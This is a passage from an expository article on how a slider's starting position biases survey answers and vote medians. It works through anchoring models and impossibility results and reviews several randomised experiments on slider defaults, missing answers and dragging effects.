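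This suggests how the federal budget vote could have had its largest peaks at the default on all four items but a visible discrepancy in the medians only for healthcare. On the other three, the true medians may have been close to the 2016 amounts, or most people in the peaks may have had true preferences on the same side of the median as the default. Both explanations are guesses, but they show that the peaks and the matching medians don't contradict each other.

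### Anchoring in an iterative vote

*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, which reports the budget vote, says that anchoring should only slow an iterative vote down, "assuming the anchoring affects different voters similarly". The parks example shows how much that prediction depends on the assumption.

An iterative vote settles at the median because voters who want more and voters who want less move the proposal by the same limit r. Now suppose that some people are content to leave the proposal where they find it. Let a be the share of would-be raisers who do not move it, and b the share of would-be cutters who do not. At a proposal x, the average change per vote is roughly

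r × [(1 − a) × (1 − F(x)) − (1 − b) × F(x)].

Setting this to zero gives the resting point:

F(x) = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

If a and b are equal, F(x) is one half and the proposal still settles at the median. If 30% of the raisers and 10% of the cutters don't move, F(x) is 0.7/1.6, or 43.75%, and the parks budget settles at 112.5. The same formula covers people who move only part of the way, because the result is the same whether 30% of the raisers don't move at all or all of them use 70% of their allowance.

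Even when a and b are equal, slowing the vote down can leave the proposal short of the median, because the limit shrinks with every vote whether or not the proposal has got there. Suppose the parks proposal starts at 100 and the limit is 30 points for the first voter, 15 for the second, 10 for the third and so on. If all voters move the proposal as far as they should, it is on average about 1 point short of the median after 200 votes. If half of the raisers and half of the cutters stay put, it is about 4 points short. It would reach the median eventually, but a real vote has to end. The federal budget vote ran less risk of this, because its limits shrank more slowly.

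Unequal anchoring would be harder to notice because the resting point does not depend on where the proposal starts. Several proposals with different starting amounts would all settle at 112.5. The convergence of the six proposals in the budget vote is therefore good evidence that the method gives a consistent answer, but not that the answer is the median. Unequal anchoring in the iterative vote would explain the healthcare gap just as well as a bias in full elicitation would.

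There is some reason to expect a and b to differ, because voters in the experiment used more of their allowance on items they cared about. If the people who want to cut an item care more about it than those who want to raise it, b will be smaller than a and the proposal will settle below the median. One could defend that result because it gives some weight to how strongly people feel, but it isn't the median the method is supposed to produce.

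### Can any voting rule withstand anchoring?

If the median is vulnerable, another rule might work better. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) asked whether any rule can give the same result however the choices are presented. They studied approval ballots, on which people mark every option they find acceptable. In their model, voters see the options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. A good option that appears early therefore makes voters less likely to approve later ones.

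They illustrate this with five voters and two projects. Two voters prefer project A, three prefer project B, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and B wins by three votes to two. If everyone sees A first, the two who prefer A approve only A, and the other three approve both. A now wins by five votes to three, though nobody's preferences have changed.

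A rule is anchor-proof if the order of presentation can never change its result. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou proved that the only anchor-proof rules are constant ones, which declare the same winners regardless of the ballots. If a rule is not constant, then in some situation one voter can change the result by switching from one ballot to another. The proof constructs preferences that would lead this voter to cast either ballot depending on the order of the options, so one susceptible voter is enough for the order to change the result.

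This argument also applies to numerical votes with untouched sliders. Unless a rule for combining numbers, such as the median or the mean, gives the same result whatever the votes, there is some situation in which changing one voter's answer, say from 90 to 110, changes the result. If that voter leaves the slider untouched and everyone else answers accurately, the result depends on whether the default is 90 or 110. No sensible rule is therefore immune to the default in every possible electorate.

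But an impossibility of this kind concerns the worst case, not how often or how far the result moves. Even in approval voting, the order of the options cannot matter if more voters rank one option first than find any other option acceptable. With numbers, the size of the error also matters. If 20% of the parks voters leave their sliders alone, the default can bring the median to any value from 105 to 135, but no further, and with snapping it may have no effect. The psychology is also different, because in the approval model an early option makes later ones look worse, whereas a slider's default draws answers towards itself.

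The most reassuring result for approval ballots does not carry over to default slider positions. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou considered an organiser who wants a particular outcome and controls the order of the options. For a broad class of rules that includes approval voting, an organiser who knows nothing about the voters' preferences has no order that is sure to be at least as good as every other. A little knowledge can change this. For example, an organiser who knows that one option is everybody's first choice can make it the sole winner by showing it first.

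When some people leave a slider untouched, the reported median is always the value closest to the default within the range that the default can reach. An organiser who wants a certain median can therefore do no better than to set the default to that value, whatever the range is. In the parks vote, with 20% of sliders untouched, an organiser who wants a median of 130 can get exactly that by setting the default to 130. A default of 100 would have given 105.

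## Surveys that randomised the starting position

In the parks example, the bias depended on how many people left the slider at its default and on what they would otherwise have answered. Randomising the starting position can provide evidence on both. Suppose one group rates a politician from 0 to 100 on a slider that starts at 75, and another group uses a slider that starts at 25. Because the assignment is random, about the same share of each group would want to answer 75 or would round to it. If 12% of the first group and 4% of the second answer exactly 75, the starting position explains the extra 8 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

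### Extra answers at the default

In *Where Should I Start?*, Liu and Conrad compared slider starting positions in four web experiments, with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. Some questions used 101-point scales, such as the feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel about a person or group from 0 to 100. On these scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that value.

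This result helps interpret the federal budget vote, where the default was also the midpoint of the line and the government's current policy. A thermometer has no current policy, and 25 and 75 are not midpoints, yet extra answers appeared at both when the handle started there. The starting position can therefore produce a spike on its own. The result at 100 is perhaps the most worrying, since anyone who leaves the handle there records the warmest feeling the scale allows.

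Liu and Conrad found no significant or consistent effect of the default position on 21-point and 7-point scales. The default also didn't affect how difficult respondents rated the survey or how satisfied they were with it, so a survey team can't rely on complaints to reveal a badly placed slider handle.

The experiments also included sliders whose handle stayed hidden until the respondent clicked or touched the line. Few answers were missing on the 21-point and 7-point scales, but relatively more were missing on the 101-point scales. Some of the people who didn't answer would presumably have ended up at the default if there had been one. The missing answers give only a rough estimate of how many, because a hidden handle may also confuse people who would have answered on an ordinary slider.

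### Why a long scale might be worse

One explanation is that small shifts don't show up on short scales. Each position on a 7-point scale covers about 14 points of a 101-point scale. Someone who feels 53 degrees of warmth but leaves the handle at 50 to save effort adds to the spike at 50 on the 101-point scale. On the 7-point scale, the same person would choose the middle position wherever the handle started. If most of the extra answers come from people who were already close to the default, as in the snapping model, the spike should shrink on a 21-point scale and nearly vanish on a 7-point one.

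Alternatively, long scales may discourage more people from answering, so more handles stay at the default. The higher rate of missing answers on the 101-point scales fits this explanation. In a vote, skipped sliders would usually bias the median more than snapping would, because people who skip may have preferred any position on the scale.

Skipping should have some effect on short scales too, but a small experiment could miss it. Suppose 15% of people would choose the middle of a 7-point scale anyway, and 8% of all respondents leave the handle there regardless of their opinion. The share of middle answers then rises from 15% to about 22%. With 250 people in each group, a standard test can only just detect a difference of that size. If 490 people are divided among four starting positions, each group has only about 120. The absence of a consistent effect on short scales is therefore better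 evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

Designers have begun to use shorter scales to reduce bias. *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms*, a study of public support for restoring tropical forests, mostly used 21-point sliders and cited Liu and Conrad for the view that longer scales can overwhelm respondents and bias their answers. A 21-point scale is reasonable for measuring agreement with a statement but would be awkward for a budget, because 21 positions on a slider from $0 to $1,200 billion are $60 billion apart. If short scales just hide small shifts in people's answers, rounding those answers to the nearest $60 billion would replace one inaccuracy with another.

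### When respondents have to move the handle

Sellers (2013), in *Sliders*, describes an online survey by the market research firm Grey Matter Research in which answers leaned toward the slider's starting position, even though respondents had to move the slider before their answer was accepted. The survey had 1,700 adult respondents and used five questions with 5-point sliders and nine with 7-point sliders. The handle started at the bottom of the scale for a third of the respondents, in the middle for a third and at the top for a third.

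Grey Matter examined the answers after about 500 people had finished. People who started in the middle were more likely to give a middle answer, and those who started at the top were more likely to give a high one. The effect was strongest for those who started at the bottom, who were up to three times as likely to choose a low number as those who started elsewhere. The firm stopped using sliders altogether.

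Since everyone had to move the handle, no answer in this survey came from an untouched slider. But a respondent who just wants to reach the next page can move the handle one step, which gives a 2 if it started at the bottom of a 7-point scale. Forced movement can therefore turn a spike at the default into a cluster beside it, which an analyst is less likely to notice. People who thought about the question but stopped adjusting the handle too soon would add to the same cluster.

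The rule also inconveniences people who agree with the default. Sellers points out that a respondent who wants the middle answer has to drag the handle away and then back. Some may not realise they can do this, which would partly hide the pull toward the default.

The threefold increase may overstate the effect. People tend to choose high answers on many rating scales, so low answers can be rare to begin with. If 5% would normally choose a low number and 30% a high one, an effect that adds 10 percentage points to each triples the low answers but increases the high answers by only a third. "Up to" also means that the figure comes from the most affected comparison. With 14 questions and about 170 people per starting position, the largest ratio is probably partly due to luck.

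Still, the pattern appeared throughout the survey, and it conflicts with Liu and Conrad's result for 7-point scales. Requiring respondents to move the slider could account for some of the difference. Sellers also looked at whole regions of the scale, such as low answers, while Liu and Conrad's finding for the long scales concerns answers exactly at the default. On a 7-point scale that starts at 4, an answer pulled from 6 to 5 would not add to the answers at 4. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but the Grey Matter survey is a reason not to assume that a short scale or a compulsory movement makes the starting position harmless.

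### Phones and numbers

In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) studied the handle's initial position and the display of numbers on the slider. Their experiments were part of two larger web surveys of students at the University of Trento in Italy, one in 2015 with 6,343 respondents and one in 2016 with 4,124. The initial position affected the answers, and students using smartphones appeared more sensitive to it than the others. Results from tablets and PCs were similar to each other.

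However, the three researchers called their findings on anchoring inconclusive. A handle can also push answers away from its starting position, as seems to have happened in Funke and colleagues' comparison of sliders with radio buttons. In the one earlier study of starting positions that DeCastellarnau could find, more people failed to answer when the handle started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left, and their answers showed more response style bias, a habit of favouring certain parts of a scale whatever the question. If a program counts an unmoved handle as no answer, a default that many people agree with will produce more missing answers, because those people may leave the handle where it is.

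Showing numbers made students at Trento round their answers more, though less so on smartphones. Rounding alone cannot explain extra answers at the default in a randomised experiment, because people round in every group. But it may make a default more attractive when the default is a round number. Liu and Conrad found their extra answers at multiples of 25, and someone who feels "about 75" has two reasons to leave a handle at 75, since it is already there and 75 is a round number. If the handle started at 73, the same person might well drag it to 75 or 70.

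Rounding can also change the shape of a histogram while leaving its average about the same. The survey software company SurveyMonkey compared sliders from 0 to 100 with boxes where people typed a number. People who typed were significantly more likely to give a multiple of 10, but the average answers were similar. Some people round up and others round down, so the errors mostly cancel.

### Zero or the previous answer

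Gosney (2024), a director at the polling firm Harris, ran the largest test, with 11,469 US adults. *Slider-scale Initiation Point, Post-stimulus* examines where the handle should start when a survey asks the same question twice. Respondents first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they were to shop with a consumer brand and to recommend it to a friend. They then learned that the brand would donate 5% of holiday purchases to a non-profit, and answered both questions again. The second pair of sliders started at zero, as the first pair had, for a random half of respondents, and at each person's own earlier answers for the rest.

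The average ratings were as follows.

| Question | Second slider started at | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Zero | 62.56 | 65.94 | 3.38 |
| Shop | Earlier answer | 62.77 | 66.76 | 3.99 |
| Recommend | Zero | 61.39 | 64.29 | 2.90 |
| Recommend | Earlier answer | 61.40 | 64.90 | 3.50 |

On the shopping question, the two groups' second ratings differed by 0.82 points, but the groups had already differed by 0.21 before the treatment, which leaves a difference of 0.61. On the recommendation question, the groups differed by 0.01 before the treatment, and one group's rating rose by 0.60 more than the other's.

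These differences are very small compared with the distance between the starting positions, which were zero in one group and about 63 on average in the other. If everyone moved the handle from its starting position towards their ideal value and stopped short by a fixed fraction of that distance, the gap of 0.61 on the shopping question would imply a fraction of about 1%, compared with more than a third in the wheel of fortune experiment.

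The gap is also too small for many people to have left the handle at zero. Each person who left it there instead of giving a typical answer would have lowered the group's total by about 66 points. If everyone else answered accurately, fewer than one person in a hundred can have done this, which would lower the median only from the 50th percentile of people's ideal values to about the 49.5th.

The starting position may have had no effect. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 30 points, two groups of this size will differ by 0.6 points or more by chance in over a quarter of surveys. Comparing the rises instead of the final ratings probably removes much of this noise, but Gosney found neither design clearly better.

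The subgroup results barely change the overall conclusion. Starting from the earlier answer raised the final shopping rating by 2.4 points among urban respondents, and the final recommendation rating by 2.2 points among baby boomers and older people. But only three of the 36 subgroup comparisons were significant at the 90% level or better, and chance would produce three or four. For both questions, the differences were smaller on mobile devices than on desktop computers, so the Harris data don't support the idea that phone users are more susceptible.

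The test may be weak evidence about sliders that start everyone at 50 or 75, because many people could find those values acceptable without having chosen them. Few respondents would have found zero a reasonable answer, since for most it meant "not at all likely" to shop a brand they had rated around 60 a minute earlier. Starting the slider at the earlier answer was also a mild intervention, because people who wanted to stay close to that answer could leave the handle there with little effect on their response.

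Gosney also thought that starting from the earlier answer gave cleaner data with less random variation. This is plausible because people who had not changed their minds didn't have to find the same spot again. But less variation doesn't prove greater accuracy, since a pull toward the earlier answer would also reduce variation by holding back people who had changed their minds.

### A large spike and a small shift

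The Harris result does not contradict Liu and Conrad's, because a default can attract many extra answers and barely move the average. The shift in the mean is

share of answers captured × average distance the default moved them.

In the example at the start of this section, a default of 75 led an extra 8% of respondents to answer 75. Suppose the true average rating is 62. If those respondents are a cross-section of everyone, the default raises their answers by 13 points on average, and the mean rises by 0.08 × 13, or about 1 point. If they would all have answered between 70 and 80, spread evenly around 75, the mean does not change.

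The spike is also much easier to detect than a shift in the mean. With 500 people in each group, an increase from 4% to 12% at a single value is far larger than chance would produce. But if answers typically differ from the average by 25 points, chance will produce a gap of at least 1 point between the group means about half the time. An experiment would need roughly 9,000 people per group for a good chance of detecting a shift that small. When a study of a few hundred people finds no significant effect on the mean, it may have been too small to detect one.

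*Incentives in Surveys* tested defaults on yes/no questions, where an answer cannot be close to the default without being equal to it. Its 864 participants answered by dragging buttons into boxes, and for a random half of them the boxes already contained an answer. Without incentives, prefilling the boxes raised the share choosing the default option by about 8 percentage points. The study deliberately used defaults that most people would reject, such as "no" for whether they had experienced love the day before, so that there would be plenty of answers to change. A slider whose default is near most people's ideal values can distort their answers less, though it may draw more answers to the default.

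If 8% of the answers in a vote stayed at the slider's starting position regardless of what people wanted, the reported median would be at about the 46th percentile of ideal values, according to the formula for untouched sliders. The size of that shift in money depends on how widely the voters disagree.

### Measuring the pull on each person

Counting only the answers left at the default misses people who move the handle but stop short of the answer they would otherwise give. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, used random starting positions to correct for this. In their survey, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then showed how far apart they took those numbers to be by placing nine sliders, for the numbers 1 to 9, along a line with fixed ends. All nine sliders started at random positions.

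Kaiser and Lepinteur assumed that people trade accuracy against effort. If a person's ideal value is a and the handle starts at d, the person chooses the answer x that makes

(a − x)² + g × (x − d)²

as small as possible, where g measures how much the person minds the effort. The best choice is

x = (1 − k) × a + k × d, with k = g / (1 + g),

which is the same rule as for a partial pull. Because d is random, it has no connection with what the person wants. If a person's sliders tend to end up further right when they start further right, the strength of that tendency is an estimate of k. The analyst can then work back to the ideal value:

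a = (x − k × d) / (1 − k).

For example, if k is 0.1, the handle started at 20, and the person answered 62, the corrected answer is (62 − 2) / 0.9, or 66.7.

With only nine sliders per person, each estimate of k is noisy. Correcting for the pull toward the random starting positions raised the average unevenness of people's spacing from 0.165 to 0.198, on a scale from 0 (equal spacing) to 1 (the most uneven spacing possible). Removing the pull can restore some unevenness, because mixing two unrelated uneven patterns tends to produce a more even one. Errors in the estimates of k would also add some, so the increase doesn't show how strong the pull was.

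The assumption about effort matters more for votes. If effort grows with the square of the distance, the first small movement takes almost no effort, so everyone moves the slider at least slightly unless their ideal value is the default. The model therefore cannot explain the extra answers Liu and Conrad found at exactly 25, 50, 75 and 100. If taking hold of the handle took a fixed amount of effort, the model would instead produce snapping, because people whose ideal value is close to the default would leave the slider there.

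A third possibility is that every point of movement costs the same amount of effort, c. The person then minimises

(a − x)² + c × |x − d|.

Anyone whose ideal value is within c/2 of the default leaves the handle alone, and everyone else stops c/2 short of their ideal, so some answers pile up at the default and the rest shift towards it. Suppose a thermometer starts at 50 and c/2 is 5 points. If 70% of people feel warmer than 55 and 25% feel colder than 45, the remaining 5% all answer 50. The mean falls by a little over 2 points, because 70% of people answer 5 points too low but 25% answer 5 points too high. The median falls by the full 5 points, because the person in the middle is among the 70% who answer too low.

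A small change in the mean therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the median. Gosney reports means but not medians. Sellers reports only how much more often people chose low, middle or high numbers, and *Incentives in Surveys* reports a share of yes/no answers. The most direct test for a vote would compare the medians of groups with different starting positions, which requires no more data than comparing their means.

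## An insurance survey that recorded untouched sliders as missing

In Liu and Conrad's experiments, the default attracted extra answers, but in a US survey experiment about car insurance, answers at the default nearly disappeared because the program recorded untouched sliders as missing. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud ran this experiment in April 2014 with 3,598 members of a consumer panel, about 1,200 each on smartphones, tablets and computers, and reported it in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?* (2015).

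The participants answered 22 rating questions about how satisfied they were with their insurer, how good its service was and how they liked to buy insurance. They chose their own device, but the researchers randomised everything else. About half of the participants used radio buttons, and the rest used sliders that started at the left end, in the middle, at the right end or off the scale. Half had 5-point scales, scored from 1 to 5, and half had 11-point scales, scored from 0 to 10. About half of each group saw numbers on the scale.

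### What counted as an answer

Slider users saw an instruction to click the handle if it was already at their answer. The program recorded that value if they clicked, and recorded nothing if they neither moved nor clicked the handle.

Suppose a customer thinks the insurer is excellent, and the handle starts at "Excellent". The program records a 5 if the customer has read the instruction and clicks the handle, but a blank if they go straight to the next page. If the handle had started at "Poor", the same customer would have dragged it to "Excellent", and the program would have recorded a 5 without any extra instruction. Recording untouched sliders as missing therefore mainly loses answers from people who agree with the default.

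The instruction matches the advice in *Exploring Slider vs. Categorical Response Formats in Web-Based Surveys* (Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum, 2015) to tell respondents that they have to move the slider to register an answer. Survey programs differ in whether they record an untouched slider as a vote for the default or as a blank. Alchemer's *How does an unanswered slider question report?* describes the same rule as in the insurance survey, where clicking the handle is enough to record the starting value. According to SmartSurvey's *Slider Scale*, its program always submits the handle's position, so respondents can't skip the question. According to Qualtrics' *Slider Question*, an unmoved slider counts as the default answer if the designer has set one, but respondents have to move the handle at least slightly if the question is compulsory.

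### Where the blanks were

About two thirds of the participants answered all 22 questions. People whose sliders started on the right or in the middle left significantly more questions blank than people who used radio buttons or whose sliders started on the left or off the scale. The average number of blanks per person was about 8 on 5-point scales and 7 on 11-point scales with a right start, and about 7 and 4 with a middle start.

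Sliders produce some missing answers anyway. Funke and Toepoel, in *Higher Item Nonresponse Rates Caused by Slider Scales in Web Surveys*, compared two kinds of slider with radio buttons among 4,180 people. For the sliders, 7.3% and 7.7% of answers were missing, compared with 3.8% for the buttons. The insurance survey had 8 blanks out of 22, or 36%, so the missing answers that sliders usually produce can explain only a small part of that rate.

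The right-start group was also faster, with a typical time of 118 seconds for the 22 questions, compared with 134 for the left-start group. In a later article for market researchers, Buskirk suggested that some very satisfied customers saw the handle already at their answer and pressed "next" without moving it.

### A gap at the default

On 5-point scales, people whose sliders started at 3 chose 3 about 85% less often than people in the other groups. This figure and the ones that follow exclude questions left blank. A histogram of these answers would show a dip at the default, whereas Liu and Conrad found a spike there.

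The answers on both sides of the gap became more common. Compared with radio buttons, the middle-start group chose 4 or 5 nearly 30% more often, and 1 or 2 at least 29% more often. It might look as if the handle had pushed people towards stronger opinions, but missing answers alone could produce this pattern. In the experiment as a whole, about 61% of answers were high, 25% were in the middle and 14% were low. Suppose 100 people would have answered in those proportions, and 22 of the 25 who wanted the middle didn't click the handle. That leaves 78 recorded answers, with these shares:

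- middle: 3 out of 78, or 3.8%, which is 85% less than 25%
- high: 61 out of 78, or 78%, which is 28% more than 61%
- low: 14 out of 78, or 18%, which is also 28% more than before.

These are close to the differences that Buskirk and colleagues found, although nobody in the example changed their opinion. The calculation is only approximate because the proportions combine both scale lengths and all formats. If it is about right, only one in eight of the people who wanted the middle answer clicked the handle as instructed, and those who didn't click account for about five of the seven or so blanks per person. The other two must have come from people who wanted a different answer or didn't want to answer.

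The gap was smaller on 11-point scales, where the middle-start group chose a middle answer about 35% less often than people who used radio buttons. However, the researchers counted 4, 5 and 6 as middle answers, and the handle started at 5. Someone who wanted a 4 or a 6 had to move it, so the gap at 5 alone was probably larger than 35%.

When the program discards answers at the default, the average of the remaining answers moves away from the default. When sliders started at the right end of 5-point scales, the share of high answers was about 15% lower than with radio buttons, because many of the missing answers were 5s. When sliders start in the middle, the average should rise if most people's opinions are above the middle. Roster and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Bayer and Thomas in which sliders that started in the middle of a 7-point scale produced higher averages than other formats.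 By contrast, when Sellers required everyone to move the handle, the answers clustered near its starting position.

### Lower totals from satisfied customers

The insurance survey added up the ratings from ten questions to get a brand score. On 5-point scales, a person who answers all ten can score between 10 and 50. The right-start group scored about 14 points lower, and the middle-start group about 9 points lower, than people who used radio buttons or whose sliders started on the left or off the scale.

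Blanks added nothing to the total, which probably explains why the middle-start group got this result despite giving a larger share of high ratings than any other group. The groups whose sliders started at 3 and 5 left about a third of the questions blank, or about three of the ten in the brand score. Three missing 3s take 9 points off the total, and three missing 5s take off 15, so the blanks can account for nearly all of both differences.

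On 11-point scales, where the maximum score was 100, the right-start group's brand score was 21 points lower than the radio-button group's on computers and tablets and 38 points lower on smartphones. Many customers in the right-start group were probably happy enough to leave the handle at the top, which lowered the score because untouched sliders were recorded as missing. An insurance company that compared these totals might wrongly conclude that its customers had become unhappy.

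Another part of the survey provides evidence that the slider's starting position had little effect on the recorded answers. At the end, the researchers repeated the question about overall satisfaction, switching people from sliders to buttons or from buttons to sliders. Among people who answered both times, 68% gave exactly the same answer. The rate was between 66% and 71% for every starting position, with no significant difference between them. If starting the slider on the right had moved many recorded answers up or down, that group should have had fewer matches. However, people may have remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would hide a small effect.

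A smaller experiment fits this explanation. In 2021, the research firm MeasuringU had 212 people rate websites with both buttons and sliders. The sliders started in the middle but had no value until the respondent clicked or dragged. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 73.0 with buttons and 74.2 with sliders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 212 people had a score in both formats, so few or no answers can have gone missing. Starting the slider in the middle apparently changes the average little when the program doesn't lose the answers of people who want the middle value. However, a sample of this size could have missed a difference of two or three points.

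### Filling in the starting value

Buskirk and colleagues replaced each blank with the slider's starting value to test whether the blanks explained the low scores. A blank on a 5-point scale became a 5 if the handle had started on the right and a 3 if it had started in the middle. If people had left the handle alone because they agreed with its position, this would restore their missing answers.

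The test works because skipping questions at random would give a different result. Suppose the average rating is 4, so the average brand score should be 40, and people skip three of the ten questions at random. Their other seven answers add up to 28 on average. Filling in three 5s would give the right-start group a score of 43, and filling in three 3s would give the middle-start group 37. The groups would then be about 6 points apart, on either side of the correct score.

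On 5-point scales, that did not happen. After the replacement, the remaining differences between the groups in overall satisfaction, brand scores and scores for how people liked to buy insurance were too small to matter. So most people who left a 5-point slider untouched seem to have wanted the value it showed, or something close to it. When the handle started at the right end, errors couldn't have cancelled out, because no rating was higher than 5. Everyone who left the handle there but wanted a lower rating would have made the repaired score too high.

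Blanks were rare when the handle started at the left, which is further evidence that people who left it untouched agreed with its position. People who skip questions regardless of their opinion should do so wherever the handle starts, but few customers wanted the lowest rating and few left the handle there. Roster and colleagues had a similar result in a small trial with Italian managers, whose sliders started at the lowest of five points. At least 32 of the 35 managers who used sliders answered each question, and nearly all of the average ratings were above the middle of the scale.

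However, this evidence has a weakness, because a satisfied but hurried customer may correct a handle that starts at "Poor" but leave one that starts at "Excellent", even if "Good" would be more accurate. In that case, starting the handle on the left reduces skipping as well as recording more agreement. The results on 5-point scales suggest that few people leave a wrong answer in place, but the results on 11-point scales are less reassuring.

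On those scales, filling in the starting value overcorrected the scores. The right-start group's repaired brand score was higher than every other group's. On the questions about how people liked to buy insurance, the repaired scores were too high for both the right-start and middle-start groups. Buskirk and colleagues warned that the repaired scores could make satisfaction look much higher than it was, while the unrepaired ones were probably too low.

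The finer scale may explain the overshoot when the handle starts at the right. A customer who would have chosen 8 or 9 with radio buttons may find 10 close enough and leave the handle there, which is the snapping described in the parks example. Filling in the missing answer as 10 then overstates it by a point or two. On a 5-point scale, the nearest alternative is a quarter of the line away, so people have more reason to move the handle.

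This explains the overshoot less well when the slider starts in the middle, because people can snap to a 5 from either side. But some of the statements about buying insurance contradicted each other, such as preferring to deal with an agent and preferring to deal directly with the company. Many people must have disagreed with at least one of them. If someone who would have answered 2 skipped such a question, filling in a 5 would overstate their agreement.

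The repeated satisfaction question could have shown more directly whether people who left the slider untouched agreed with its default, because they all saw the same question with radio buttons too. If most people who ignored a handle at 10 chose 10 with the buttons, rather than 6 or 7, they had agreed with the default. The paper reports how well the two answers matched when people gave both, but not what people chose with the buttons after leaving the slider blank.

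### Counting or discarding untouched votes

Whoever counts the votes has to decide how to treat an untouched slider. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* mentions no rule for discarding untouched sliders in the federal budget vote, and the tall bars at the 2016 amounts suggest that the researchers counted them. Under the insurance survey's rule, those bars would have been much shorter, and some might have become gaps.

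The parks vote shows how this choice affects the median. The voters' ideal values are again spread evenly from 60 to 180, with a true median of 120, and the slider starts at 100. One sixth of the voters leave it untouched, but their reasons differ between the rows of the table.

| Who leaves the slider at 100 | Median if untouched sliders count | Median if they are discarded |
|---|---|---|
| People whose ideal value is within 10 points of 100 | 120 | 130 |
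| A cross-section of all voters | 108 | 120 |
| Half from each group | 114.5 | 125.5 |

The middle column repeats the earlier results for snapping and skipping. Discarding the untouched sliders reverses which case gives the wrong median. If those voters are content with 100, discarding them removes votes only from below the median, so it rises to 130. If they are a cross-section of voters who skipped the question, discarding them doesn't bias the median, because the remaining voters are still representative.

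Counting untouched sliders can therefore pull the median towards the default, while discarding them can push it away. When some voters leave the slider alone because they agree with the default and others skip it at random, the true median lies between the two results, as in the last row. An organiser can calculate both from the same ballots if the program records whether each voter touched the slider. If the two medians are close, the decision about untouched sliders makes little difference. But the true median can also lie outside that range. If the people who left the handle at 100 mostly wanted much more than 120, even the higher median would be too low.

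Customers know how satisfied they are with their insurer, so those who left a handle alone in that survey may plausibly have agreed with the default. Voters may not know how much a government should spend on transportation, and more of them may leave the handle alone for that reason. The insurance results therefore can't show that most of the voters whose answers formed the peaks in the budget vote wanted the 2016 amounts.

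Discarding untouched sliders can also make the counted votes less representative of the electorate. Funke and Toepoel found that people with little formal education were especially likely to leave answers missing on sliders. Counting those blanks as abstentions would give these voters less influence, even if some of them had left the slider alone because they agreed with it. In a budget vote that starts from current spending, many voters may actively support the default. If only one in eight of them clicked the handle to confirm it, as the insurance results suggest, the votes of the other seven would not be counted.

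## Dragging, clicking and questions with a known answer

Everyone in Sellers's survey had to move the handle, so untouched sliders cannot explain the pull toward the starting position there. The pull must also arise while people are moving the handle. They may choose differently while dragging, or they may know what they want and stop before they reach it. Researchers recently asked people for their opinions in one set of experiments and told them exactly where to put the handle in another.

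### A starting point that nobody could choose

In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, Brucks and Levav (2025) compared sliders with radio buttons in a series of experiments with 22,722 participants. They thought earlier comparisons had failed to separate the effect of the default from the effect of dragging. Liu and Conrad, for example, had compared sliders that started at a valid answer with text boxes that started empty.

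To separate the two, Brucks and Levav gave both formats the same invalid starting point. In the first experiment, the scale ran from 1 to 8, but the slider's handle started at 0 and the row of radio buttons had 0 already selected. The instructions explained that 0 was only a placeholder, and the page did not accept it as an answer, so nobody could leave the default in place because they agreed with it, were content with it or wanted to skip the question. The slider could stop only at whole numbers and was the same size as the row of buttons, so the two groups differed only in whether they dragged or clicked.

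The 5,426 people in this experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, like the voters in the federal budget experiment. They answered nine kinds of question, including personality ratings, moral judgments, numerical estimates and how much they would pay for things. The average answer was 4.75 with sliders and 4.95 with buttons. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, gives averages of 3.77 and 4.02 for the statement "I am bossy". Slider answers were lower for every kind of question, although the difference for attitudes narrowly missed statistical significance. Brucks and Levav also found the difference when participants had a material incentive to answer truthfully, which makes carelessness about unimportant questions a less likely explanation.

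Across all the experiments, the average gap was 0.154 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.128 to 0.179. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of this size means a randomly chosen slider user gives an answer closer to the start than a randomly chosen button user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

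For a vote on a single question, the gap should be compared with the spread of individual answers. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.2 points, only 8% of the standard deviation of about 2.4. If dragging lowered everyone's answer by that much, the median would fall to about the 47th percentile of the answers people would have given with buttons. In the parks vote, the city would then spend about 116 instead of 120.

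An experiment with one question would need more than 2,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap this small. So the result doesn't conflict with that of Liu and Conrad, who found no consistent effect on 7-point scales.

The 0.2-point gap also leaves out any influence the starting point had on both groups, so it measures only what dragging adds. Button users saw the 0 selected too, and if that drew their answers towards the low end, the comparison subtracts that effect.

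### Deciding while dragging

Brucks and Levav think people consider the options and decide before they click a radio button, but can start dragging a slider before they decide. For example, a person asked how happy they are on a scale from 1 to 7 drags the handle to 1 and briefly considers it, then does the same with 2, and so on until they reach a number that seems right. They pay some attention to each option they pass, and people are more likely to choose an option they have paid attention to. In earlier experiments that Brucks and Levav cite, people were more likely to choose a snack when researchers got them to look at it slightly longer than another.

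A few early stops are enough to produce the result. If one in five slider answers were one option closer to the start than it would have been with buttons, the average would fall by 0.2. Some people who stop early may be happy with their answers. Someone who would accept 4, 5 or 6 can stop at 4 when coming from the left and at 6 when coming from the right. The iterative budget votes suggested that many voters are indifferent over a range in this way. If these voters all come from the same side and stop at the near edge of their range, the median can move.

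In further experiments, the effect reversed when the slider started on the right. Slider users then gave higher answers than button users, so sliders don't simply make people prefer low numbers. The effect also appeared when the options had no natural order or size, so it doesn't depend on sliders making quantities look larger or smaller, which is how some earlier researchers had explained differences between formats.

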